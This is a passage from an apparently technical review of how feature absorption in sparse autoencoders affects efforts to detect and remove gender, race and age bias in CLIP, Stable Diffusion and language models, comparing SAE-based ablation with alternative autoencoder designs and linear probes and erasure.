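| UTKFace, gender | 0.134 → 0.124 | 0.040 → 0.047 |
| UTKFace, race | 0.124 → 0.145 | 0.124 → 0.137 |

Bias fell in five cases and rose in three. Another version, which uses paraphrases of the query and no information about gender or race, had lower bias in seven of the eight. Taking the median SAE activations over the paraphrases, without the rescaling, lowered the FairFace scores further. Finding the demographic latents therefore doesn't seem to have helped the most in these searches.

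The method did better when CLIP had to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 61.2% to 70.9% on the smaller model, and overall accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. Searches for hair colours also became more precise.

An ablation in the supplement to *SEM* is relevant to the problem with absorbing latents. It removes the content score, so M never exceeds 1 and the method can't amplify a latent. KL divergence fell from 0.240 to 0.110 on stereotyped searches of CelebA with the smaller model. KL divergence would fall like this if the amplified latents carried gender, but the precision of the hair colour searches also fell, from 72.9% to 64.1%. Less relevant results can look fairer because they are closer to a random selection. On FairFace with the larger model, removing the content score made both gender and race bias worse.

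### Removing encoder directions

Select-and-Project works on image embeddings from ViT-B/16, using an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on about 37 million images. The main version selects the 16 latents whose values before the nonlinearity differ most between photos of men and photos of women. A logistic classifier learns to predict gender from these 16 values, and its weights w combine the latents' encoder rows e into one direction:

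v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₆e₁₆

The method then removes this direction from every embedding x:

x′ = x − [(x · v) / (v · v)] v

Unlike zeroing, this projection also works on embeddings for which the latents are silent.

Bărbălau and colleagues compared encoder rows with decoder columns, and compared the weighted sum with a projection that removes all 16 directions separately. They also tried two other ways to select the latents, by their weights in a linear probe and by how well they track CLIP's similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a male". The table gives KL divergence for gender on CelebA, which is 0.114 for the unmodified model.

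| Selection | Latents zeroed | 16 decoder directions | 16 encoder directions | Decoder sum | Encoder sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between genders | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| Linear probe | 0.260 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Similarity to prompts | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.123 |

The encoder does better in four of the six comparisons, worse in one, and nearly the same in the other. It also does better in the only comparison reported on FairFace, with 0.042 against 0.105.

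Removing 16 encoder directions gives the lowest bias but damages other information, lowering the worst group's AUROC for hair colour from 0.755 to 0.629. The weighted sum keeps it at 0.752 but reduces bias less than half as much. Bărbălau and colleagues claim a 3.2-fold improvement over ordinary use of SAEs. That figure compares the weighted sum's bias of 0.079 with the 0.260 from zeroing latents chosen by a probe, a method that leaves the model more biased than it was originally. Zeroing better-chosen latents lowers bias to 0.061 but nearly destroys the information about hair colour.

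### Can absorption explain the encoder's advantage?

Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions diverge. In the earlier proof, full absorption leaves the "female" latent's decoder column at f₁ but changes its encoder row to f₁ − f₂. The table shows what remains after projecting along each direction.

| Direction removed | "Woman" | "Mother" |
|---|---|---|
| None | f₁ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Decoder column, f₁ | 0 | f₂ |
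| Encoder row, f₁ − f₂ | ½f₁ + ½f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |

The decoder column removes gender from both "woman" and "mother" and keeps motherhood. The encoder row removes only half of the gender from "woman", adds some motherhood to it, and has no effect on "mother". With a single general latent, the decoder should therefore work better than the encoder under absorption, which is the opposite of what Bărbălau and colleagues mostly found.

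A weighted sum changes this. The "mother" latent's encoder row is f₂, so adding the two rows gives

(f₁ − f₂) + f₂ = f₁

which is exactly the gender direction. A gender classifier has a reason to weight the two latents equally, because each woman activates one of them. The same sum of decoder columns gives

f₁ + (f₁ + f₂) = 2f₁ + f₂

which includes some motherhood. Absorption therefore favours the encoder for weighted sums. It should make no difference when the projection removes both latents' directions separately, because the two encoder rows and the two decoder columns span the same plane. In the actual results, the encoder's largest leads came from removing all 16 directions separately, and its leads with weighted sums were small or absent. Absorption of "female" by more specific latents doesn't predict this pattern.

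The prediction also depends on which feature is the parent. If "human" is the parent and a "female" latent has absorbed it, that latent's encoder row contains only gender, while its decoder column also contains "human". The encoder row is then the better one to remove. Bărbălau and colleagues describe their latents as "human + female" and "human + male", but they say this mixture is in the encoder rows, whereas absorption would put it in the decoder columns.

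Part of the encoder's advantage may have a simpler cause. The classifier learns its weights from the encoder's outputs, so the weighted sum of encoder rows is by construction a direction that separates men from women, but the same weights applied to decoder columns may not give such a direction. This difference doesn't explain the results with 16 separate directions. To test for absorption, researchers could compare the encoder and decoder directions of each selected latent with a gender probe and check whether the latent fails to activate on particular kinds of women.

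### One direction per profession

SAE Debias changes how Stable Diffusion reads a prompt. It trains an SAE on the text encoder's activations for 257,478 biographies from Bias in Bios. For each of the 28 professions, it subtracts the average latent activations for women from those for men:

Δh = average for men − average for women

For a profession outside the dataset, the method uses a weighted mixture of the 28 directions. When someone enters a prompt, it passes Δh through the decoder and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the activation at the word for the profession.

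This design avoids having to find the right latents. Because the decoder is linear, passing Δh through it gives the difference between the average reconstructions for men and women, whether gender is in one latent, split across a hundred, or absorbed into a "nurse" latent. The SAE may therefore be unnecessary. If its reconstructions are accurate, subtracting the average activations directly should give nearly the same direction, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

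Another problem with the formula is that a negative multiple of "men minus women" always moves the prompt towards the female average. This could reduce the bias for plumbers, but it would increase it for nurses, whom the model already tends to depict as women.

The main test uses prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a plumber" for 83 professions, with ten images each. Another model classifies the person in each image as male or female in appearance, and the skew score is the share of the more common gender in each profession, averaged across professions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a difference of about 14 of the 830 images. Most of the bias remained, since a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman in each image would score about 62%. The score for the newer SDXL model improved by more than 6%.

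On SDXL, however, the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell from 13.8 to 10.3. The paper concludes that image quality is not significantly affected, but this is true only of the three older models. SDXL also began to make some mistakes when the prompt specified a gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate of such mistakes fell from 0.84% to 0.06%.

### What remains after debiasing

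A method can improve fairness scores without removing gender information. In a photo search, gender influences the ranking only if both the query and the photo embeddings encode it, so neutralising the query is enough to balance the results. This leaves the photo embeddings unchanged, so a classifier trained on them can still predict gender.

Of the four papers, only the one on DeBiasLens tests how well a classifier can predict the attribute after debiasing. The supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* gives these accuracies:

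| Embedding | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 55.6% | 71.0% |
| Debiased, α = 0.6 | 95.2% | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Reconstruction only, α = 1 | 92.7% | 51.4% | 62.6% |

At the setting used for most of the fairness results, all three attributes are about as easy to predict as before. This is unsurprising because the mixture keeps 40% of the original embedding, and a classifier can use a weakened signal as long as it is consistent. The last row is more informative because none of the original embedding is left, yet the classifier still identifies gender 92.7% of the time. There is no comparison with a reconstruction that keeps every latent on, so the small drop may come from the reconstruction rather than from zeroing the latents.

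An and colleagues argue that no single direction can consistently separate the groups in the reconstruction, because different photos activate different latents. If their classifier is linear, as their discussion implies, its accuracy on gender shows that one direction still separates men from women very well. They suggest that the remaining bias comes from different latents in different photos, which is what splitting or absorption would produce. They don't identify these latents, so the bias could equally come from latents that merely correlate with gender.

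Guimard and colleagues used probes only before debiasing. They wrote prompts that combined 100 professions with each gender equally often, trained a probe to predict the profession, and then tried to predict gender from that probe's outputs. On the smaller model, the gender predictions were correct 92.3% of the time with CLIP's embeddings and 80.0% with the SAE's latents, where 50% would mean complete separation. The SAE's latents separate gender from profession better than CLIP's embeddings do, but far from completely.

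The only result reported after debiasing is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of paired phrases such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", which rose from 0.956 to 0.974. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so the distance between paired phrases shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23. About three-quarters of the difference remained, and a probe might still separate the two genders easily.

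Bărbălau and colleagues don't report whether a probe can still detect gender after their projection, which removes one direction but may leave gender readable along others. The SAE Debias paper doesn't report a probe either, but the method isn't meant to remove gender completely, since a prompt for "a woman who works as a plumber" should still produce a woman.

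## Comparing remedies: other autoencoder designs, groups of latents and linear probes

If a "female" latent fails to activate on mentions of mothers, a researcher can train a different kind of SAE, combine the latent with others, or use labelled examples to train a linear probe for gender on the model's activations. The evidence for new SAE designs comes mostly from spelling tasks, synthetic data and general text. Only a few studies have tried these remedies on gender, and even fewer on race or age.

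### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose an SAE that works like a set of Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. With nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors:

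loss = ‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖²

Here âᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents. A penalty or a Top-K limit keeps the latents sparse, as in other SAEs.

The two-feature proof shows why this protects a general latent. Suppose "female" comes first and "mother" second, and the nested sizes are 1 and 2. The full SAE still reconstructs everything perfectly at any degree of absorption δ. But the inner SAE has only the "female" latent, which adds (1 − δ)f₁ on a mother, so its error is

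‖(f₁ + f₂) − (1 − δ)f₁‖² = 1 + δ²

The 1 is the information about motherhood, which the inner SAE cannot represent. The δ² is a new cost of absorption. If the inner error has weight w in the loss, the part that depends on δ is

w p₁₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

which is smallest at δ = λ/(2w). With λ = 0.05 and w = 1, δ falls from 1 to 0.025.

This protection works only if some nested size includes the "female" latent but not the "mother" latent. If the two always enter together, the usual incentive for absorption returns. Bussmann and colleagues therefore try drawing the sizes at random during training, as well as fixing them in advance. *SynthSAEBench* explains that the nested losses encourage the SAE to put common, general concepts first. "Female" should therefore be protected, but a rarer attribute such as "elderly" might come so late in the order that it gets little protection.

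In a toy model with a tree of parent and child features, a standard SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues also found what may be the only documented case of absorption in a gender latent. They trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model for children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", and a latent for that name fired instead. They contrast this with a Matryoshka SAE of 25,000 latents at the same average sparsity. The example shows that absorption can affect gender latents, but one name is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

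### The price of protecting general latents

The inner SAEs are narrow, and narrow SAEs are prone to hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a related feature. *Feature Hedging* identifies this as a weakness of Matryoshka SAEs. To see the trade-off, let the "female" latent add f₁ + βf₂, where β is the amount of motherhood mixed in. On "woman", both the inner and the full SAE then wrongly add βf₂. On "mother", the inner SAE gains from the mixture, because it lacks only (1 − β)f₂. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, the relevant part of the loss is

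(1 + w)p₁₀β² + w p₁₁(1 − β)²

and it is smallest at

β = w p₁₁ / [(1 + w)p₁₀ + w p₁₁]

The table uses the earlier frequencies, with women who are not mothers in 20% of inputs and mothers in 5%.

| Weight of the inner error, w | Absorption, δ | Hedging, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard SAE) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Each column shows one fault calculated as if the other were absent, so the numbers are only a guide. They suggest that a small weight on the inner error removes most of the absorption, while a larger weight mainly adds hedging. With hedging, zeroing a "female" latent also removes a little information about motherhood or nursing from the model's representations of women who are neither mothers nor nurses.

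Matryoshka training can also lose detail. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues calculate when an SAE stops representing the differences between the children of one parent. If the first latent is fixed to the parent's direction, the SAE drops these differences once the penalty per latent exceeds α², where α measures their size. For two active children and α² = 0.25, fixing the first latent lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25.

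*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the *SAEBench* results on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, and were best or nearly best at spurious correlation removal, the test that includes gender and professions. The absorption result is more useful because Chanin found problems with the spurious correlation test. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately and take modestly longer to train.

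Matryoshka SAEs don't always have lower absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small at three widths and three levels of sparsity. In all nine settings, the Matryoshka SAE had higher mean absorption on first letters than the Top-K SAE. On concept families such as weekdays and animals, at a width of 24,576 latents, its absorption was lower than Top-K's at an L0 of 60 (32.0% against 49.2%) but higher at 240 (59.4% against 54.3%). One possible reason for the first-letter result, which the experiments don't test, is that first-letter latents contribute too little to reconstruction to be placed among the early latents.

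The Matryoshka design is already in wide use. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the Gemma 3 models use a Matryoshka loss, so researchers who download one get some protection against absorption without training their own SAE. DeBiasLens also used the design, but measured bias rather than absorption.

### Tied weights and orthogonality penalties

In the proof, absorption changes the "female" latent's encoder row to f₁ − δf₂ but leaves its decoder column at f₁. Tying the weights forces the two to be equal. If both were f₁ − δf₂, the SAE would reconstruct "woman" with some motherhood subtracted, so absorption would cause reconstruction error.

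A toy experiment with the same four orthogonal features confirmed this. With tied weights, the SAE recovered all of them, including the parent and child. It also recovered ten features represented in nine dimensions, where every pair overlaps slightly, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect. These experiments used only artificial data, so they don't show whether tying the weights would protect a gender latent in a language model from absorption.

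Tying the encoder to the decoder causes problems when features overlap strongly. If "female" and "mother" have a cosine of 0.5, a tied "mother" latent without a bias fires at half strength whenever "female" is active. An untied encoder can avoid this by responding only to the part of the "mother" direction that "female" doesn't share. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that encoder and decoder directions do differ in trained SAEs. The average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder was 0.57, and it was lower for latents that closely resembled others. A difference between encoder and decoder therefore doesn't prove absorption.

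OrtSAE, introduced in 2025, leaves the weights untied and penalises similar decoder columns. According to *MetaSAEs* (2026), it compares columns within chunks of the decoder. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty on the squared dot products between columns. In the running example, the two columns have a dot product of 0 without absorption and 0.71 with full absorption, so the penalty rises from 0 to 0.5. However, an absorbing latent may resemble its parent only slightly. The "short" latent and the "starts with S" probe have a cosine of 0.12, which would give a penalty of just 0.014. And if the model's own "female" and "mother" directions have a cosine of 0.5, the correct solution has a penalty of 0.25. *MetaSAEs* instead penalises a latent whose column the SAE could rebuild from a few other directions.

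Not every kind of orthogonality helps. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder row and another's decoder column, to avoid having several latents for one concept such as "dog". With the proof's weights, the relevant products are

"female" encoder and "mother" decoder: (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

"mother" encoder and "female" decoder: f₂·f₁ = 0

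Both are zero at every δ, so this penalty would not discourage absorption at all.

### A penalty across many inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties treating each input separately, so nothing rewards the SAE for representing gender in the same way across inputs. Their method computes the L2 norm of each latent's activations over a batch, then penalises the sum of these norms for pairs of latents with similar decoder columns.

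Consider a batch with 200 women who are not mothers and 50 who are. Using unit-length decoder columns, the two penalties are as follows.

| Absorption, δ | Ordinary sum of activations | Penalty across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300.0 | √250 + √50 = 22.88 |
| 1/3 | 286.0 | √222.2 + √55.6 = 22.36 |
| 1 | 270.7 | √200 + √100 = 24.14 |

The ordinary penalty is lowest at full absorption. The batch penalty is highest there and lowest at δ = 1/3, so by itself it would leave some absorption. More generally, its minimum is at δ = 1/(1 + √R), where R compares the squared activations of the parent when alone with those of the child. Jin and colleagues report a median R of about 82 in trained SAEs, which would put the minimum at roughly 0.10. Their guarantee requires δ to be above a certain level, as it was for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. They describe the rest as marginal cases with little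 absorption.

They also report that the method reduces splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. But it depends on finding the right pairs of latents. It compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour in the decoder, and weights the penalty by the square of their cosine similarity. If a latent for the name "Aisha" has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the "female" latent, the weight is 0.01. None of the papers on these penalties appears to measure absorption of gender, race or age.

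### Subspace-aware SAEs

Some concepts may need more than one direction. Months form a ring in a model's activations, and ages form a curve. If a latent can add only one direction, an SAE has to represent such a shape with many latents, each covering a small part. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when fewer latents can fire together than the shape has dimensions, the number of latents needed grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

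Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, organises the decoder columns into groups:

1. The encoder computes several numbers for each group, such as six for a group with six columns.
2. The SAE ranks the groups by the length of these lists of numbers and keeps only the strongest.
3. Every column in a selected group can contribute to the reconstruction at no extra cost.

An additional penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than necessary. A "female" group could in principle stay active on "woman", "mother" and "actress" and use its other columns to represent the differences between them.

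The table compares designs with 24,576 decoder columns and an L0 of 120 on GPT-2 Small. A reconstruction score of 100% means that inserting the SAE doesn't make the model's predictions worse. The description score measures how well a written explanation predicts when a latent or group fires.

| SAE | Letters, mean absorption | Letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full | Reconstruction | Descriptions |
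|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

The subspace-aware SAE has the least absorption, but its reconstruction score is 1.3 points short of perfect, about three times the shortfall of the others. The comparison on families also favours it somewhat, because each group counts as one unit, so a parent and its children can share a group without this counting as absorption. Reducing each group from six columns to two raised mean absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% on families, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% on letters. Letters are a fairer test because each column is counted separately. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption on letters than the subspace-aware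 SAE (9.1% against 10.7%).

Large groups of latents can also make debiasing less precise. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons. If another group similarly covered gender, age and family roles, zeroing it would remove all three. To remove only gender, a researcher would have to find the gender direction within the group, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that the coordinates inside a group aren't automatically interpretable.

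Removing a subspace can also leave much of the behaviour in place. In Mistral-7B, removing the month group's subspace from the activation at an earlier mention of a month lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing subspaces from control groups had almost no effect. The study did not test absorption on gender, race or age, although the curve for ages suggests that this design might suit age well.

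### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) test their design on gender in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They train the autoencoder on the difference between the activations for two texts, so whatever the texts share cancels out. For "father" and "mother", parenthood cancels out and the change of gender remains. The sparsity constraint favors representing each difference with as few changed concepts as possible.

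The method doesn't require labels, but it couldn't separate gender from profession if every pair that differed in gender also differed in profession. Joshi and colleagues prove that it recovers the concepts that vary if concepts are linear in the activations and, for each concept, that concept stays fixed in some pairs while the other concepts change.

They measure the correlation between the learned units and the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. The table gives results on Gemma-2-2B.

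| Method | Masculine and feminine words | Two correlated concepts | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

All the methods do reasonably well on single words that differ only in gender. The new design has its largest advantage when two concepts are correlated, as gender and occupation usually are. On real biographies, however, the linear probe was clearly the best. The new design's score on them varied by about 0.21 between runs, so its lead over the Gemma Scope SAE is uncertain.

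Joshi and colleagues also added their gender direction to Gemma's activations while the model continued prompts about professions associated with men. Their direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the Gemma Scope direction did, but this comparison is meaningful only if the two directions have similar lengths. The results show that the method can find a gender direction, but the researchers did not measure absorption, so the results don't show whether one of the method's units responds to every kind of woman.

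### Combining latents that already exist

Retraining an SAE takes a lot of compute, and many researchers use public ones. They can keep the SAE and look for other latents that carry the missing part of the concept. If they have labeled data, they can find these latents with a k-sparse probe or the group-building method of Klotz and colleagues. Both methods can identify the "mother" latent as useful for detecting women, but neither shows whether it contains the "female" direction. This matters for ablation, though not for counting women, because zeroing the "mother" latent won't remove the "female" direction if the latent contains only motherhood.

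To choose which latents to ablate, one can take the cases where a linear probe detects gender but the "female" latent is inactive, and rank the active latents by how much each adds along the probe direction. This would find an absorbing latent even if its decoder column points mostly in another direction, as the column for the "short" latent does.

Clustering latents by the similarity of their decoder columns needs no labels, but it misses related latents whose columns are dissimilar. Dalili and Mahdavi linked latents in a Mistral-7B SAE whenever their cosine was at least 0.5. Their clusters typically had 1.67 times as many latents as the dimensions needed to capture most of their variation, which suggests redundancy. The same threshold would link "female" to a "mother" latent with a cosine of 0.71, but not to a latent for one woman's name with a cosine of 0.12. Peng and colleagues list a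 similarly narrow latent, for people named Katie or Kathryn, among the concepts found in speeches from the US Congress.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that there isn't one correct measure of similarity. Decoder similarity compares the directions that two latents add. Activation similarity measures how much they fire together:

E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

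Here hⱼ and hₖ are the activations of the two latents and E is the average over inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that one measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Applied to the running example, the measures give these values:

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of a split "female" concept with the same direction | 1 | 0 |
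| "Female" and a "mother" latent that has fully absorbed it | 0.71 | 0 |
| "Female" and "mother" without absorption | 0 | 0.45 |

A search for latents that fire together with "female" would therefore find "mother" only when there is no absorption. Comparing the latents' effects on the output doesn't solve this. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two latents' effects can't exceed their activation similarity, so the effect similarity is also zero for the first two pairs.

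Suvorikova and colleagues offer a more promising approach that compares two SAEs. It distributes each latent's activity over the other SAE's latents so that the total mismatch is as low as possible. Suppose a small SAE has an intact "female" latent, and in a larger SAE a "mother" latent has absorbed a fifth of that latent's activity. In their idealised model, the method assigns 80% of the small SAE's latent to the larger SAE's "female" latent and 20% to "mother". A researcher could use these shares to list likely absorbing latents without gender labels. But the proof considers only the latents involved, and the shares may be less clear in a complete SAE, where all latents are matched at once. The experiments compare SAEs trained from different starting points and do not test demographic latents.

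### Why a larger group removes too much

Adding latents to a group raises recall but also adds false positives. If each of 20 latents wrongly fires on 1% of texts, and these errors are independent, a rule that labels a text when any of them fires will wrongly label 18% of texts. Higher thresholds can reduce these errors, but the group will then miss weak activations again.

For ablation, the problem is everything else in the added latents. If a latent's decoder column has length 1 and a cosine of c with the gender direction, only c² of its squared length concerns gender:

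| Latent set to zero | Cosine with gender | Share of the removed content that is gender |
|---|---|---|
| "Female" | 1 | 100% |
| "Mother" with full absorption | 0.71 | 50% |
| A latent for one name, similar to "short" | 0.12 | 1.4% |

To remove gender from all names this way, the researcher would have to erase the model's information about who the named people are. This may be acceptable for a classifier that only needs to recognise professions, but it would be much worse for a language model summarising a biography.

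A more precise edit subtracts only the gender direction from each decoder column and leaves the latents on. But this requires a reliable gender direction, which usually comes from a linear probe. Anyone with such a direction can apply it directly to the model's activations, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Linear probes as detectors

A linear probe has no sparsity penalty, so its training does not favour leaving out mothers. In the two-feature example, a probe pointing along f₁ gives 1 for both "woman" and "mother". A probe can fail in other ways, for instance if the labelled examples contain too few mothers or if most of the women in them are nurses.

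The main comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and compared them with classifiers trained on SAE latents. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy. They also tested unbalanced classes, small training sets and incorrect labels, where a short list of meaningful latents might have helped. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE classifiers did not outperform the ordinary ones in any of these settings. The task about historical figures, mentioned earlier, concerned gender, but the overall result provides little evidence about demographic attributes in particular.

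Peng and colleagues also describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) on 500 concepts in synthetic text. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE for steering. Partly because of these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

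Joshi and colleagues compared a probe with the Gemma Scope SAE on gender. The probe did only slightly better on single words but far better on biographies. This would be expected if gender in real text involves many different cues, though the experiment can't show whether absorption, splitting or something else limited the SAE. The probe also had the advantage of training on the gender labels.

### Removing gender with a linear edit

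Linear concept erasure uses labels to find the part of the activations that predicts gender and removes it. The simplest version projects out a single direction v, as Bărbălau and colleagues did with image embeddings. They built v from SAE latents. If v is instead the difference between the average activation for women and the average for men, the projection makes the two averages equal. No linear classifier with a standard convex loss, such as logistic regression, can then predict gender better than a constant guess across the whole dataset.

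This guarantee is stronger than anything ablation offers, since it doesn't depend on which latents happen to hold gender. But it covers only linear classifiers and only the dataset as a whole. In the earlier example, women were 90% of the nurses and 40% of the professors. With equal numbers in each profession, nurses are 69% of the women and 14% of the men. If n is what distinguishes nurses from professors, the difference between the averages is

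v = f₁ + 0.55n

Any linear edit P that makes the averages equal must turn v into zero, which means that

P(f₁) = −0.55 P(n)

If the edit keeps some information about being a nurse, it also keeps some of f₁, so a linear classifier trained on the nurses alone could still tell the women from the men. The researcher can avoid this by using the same share of women in each profession when calculating the averages, which makes v exactly f₁. For race or age, the same calculation would have to balance whatever is correlated with those attributes in the data, which is difficult if nobody has labelled it.

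Erasure also affects only the layer where it is applied, so the edit has to be repeated in later layers if they can recompute gender from a name or an occupation. It removes legitimate uses of gender along with illegitimate ones. In medical notes, for example, removing sex entirely might remove information needed for a diagnosis.

### What an SAE can still contribute

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, and their argument applies to bias audits too. A probe for race can measure how much race affects a model's decisions, but it won't reveal that the model is reacting to whether a patient's note mentions an arrest. Peng and colleagues add that newer studies have found SAEs more competitive even for known concepts, particularly when cost matters.

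The other argument for SAEs is that a person can see what an edit removes. SHIFT relied on this by having people judge each latent before switching it off. A probe gives only a direction, and its weights don't show whether that direction represents gender alone or also childcare, nursing and politeness. Inspection has limits, though, because a label such as "nurse" doesn't show that the latent has absorbed part of the "female" direction.

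A researcher could combine the two approaches by erasing gender with a linear edit, running the activations through an SAE before and after the edit, and listing the latents that change most. If latents for nursing or childcare became much weaker, the edit probably removed information about occupations along with gender, and the researcher could collect more balanced labels. Absorption would complicate this check, because a "nurse" latent's encoder might not respond to the gender information that its decoder adds. The check would still be less risky than ablating latents, because the researcher would use the SAE only to inspect the edit, so an error in one latent would not change the model's output.
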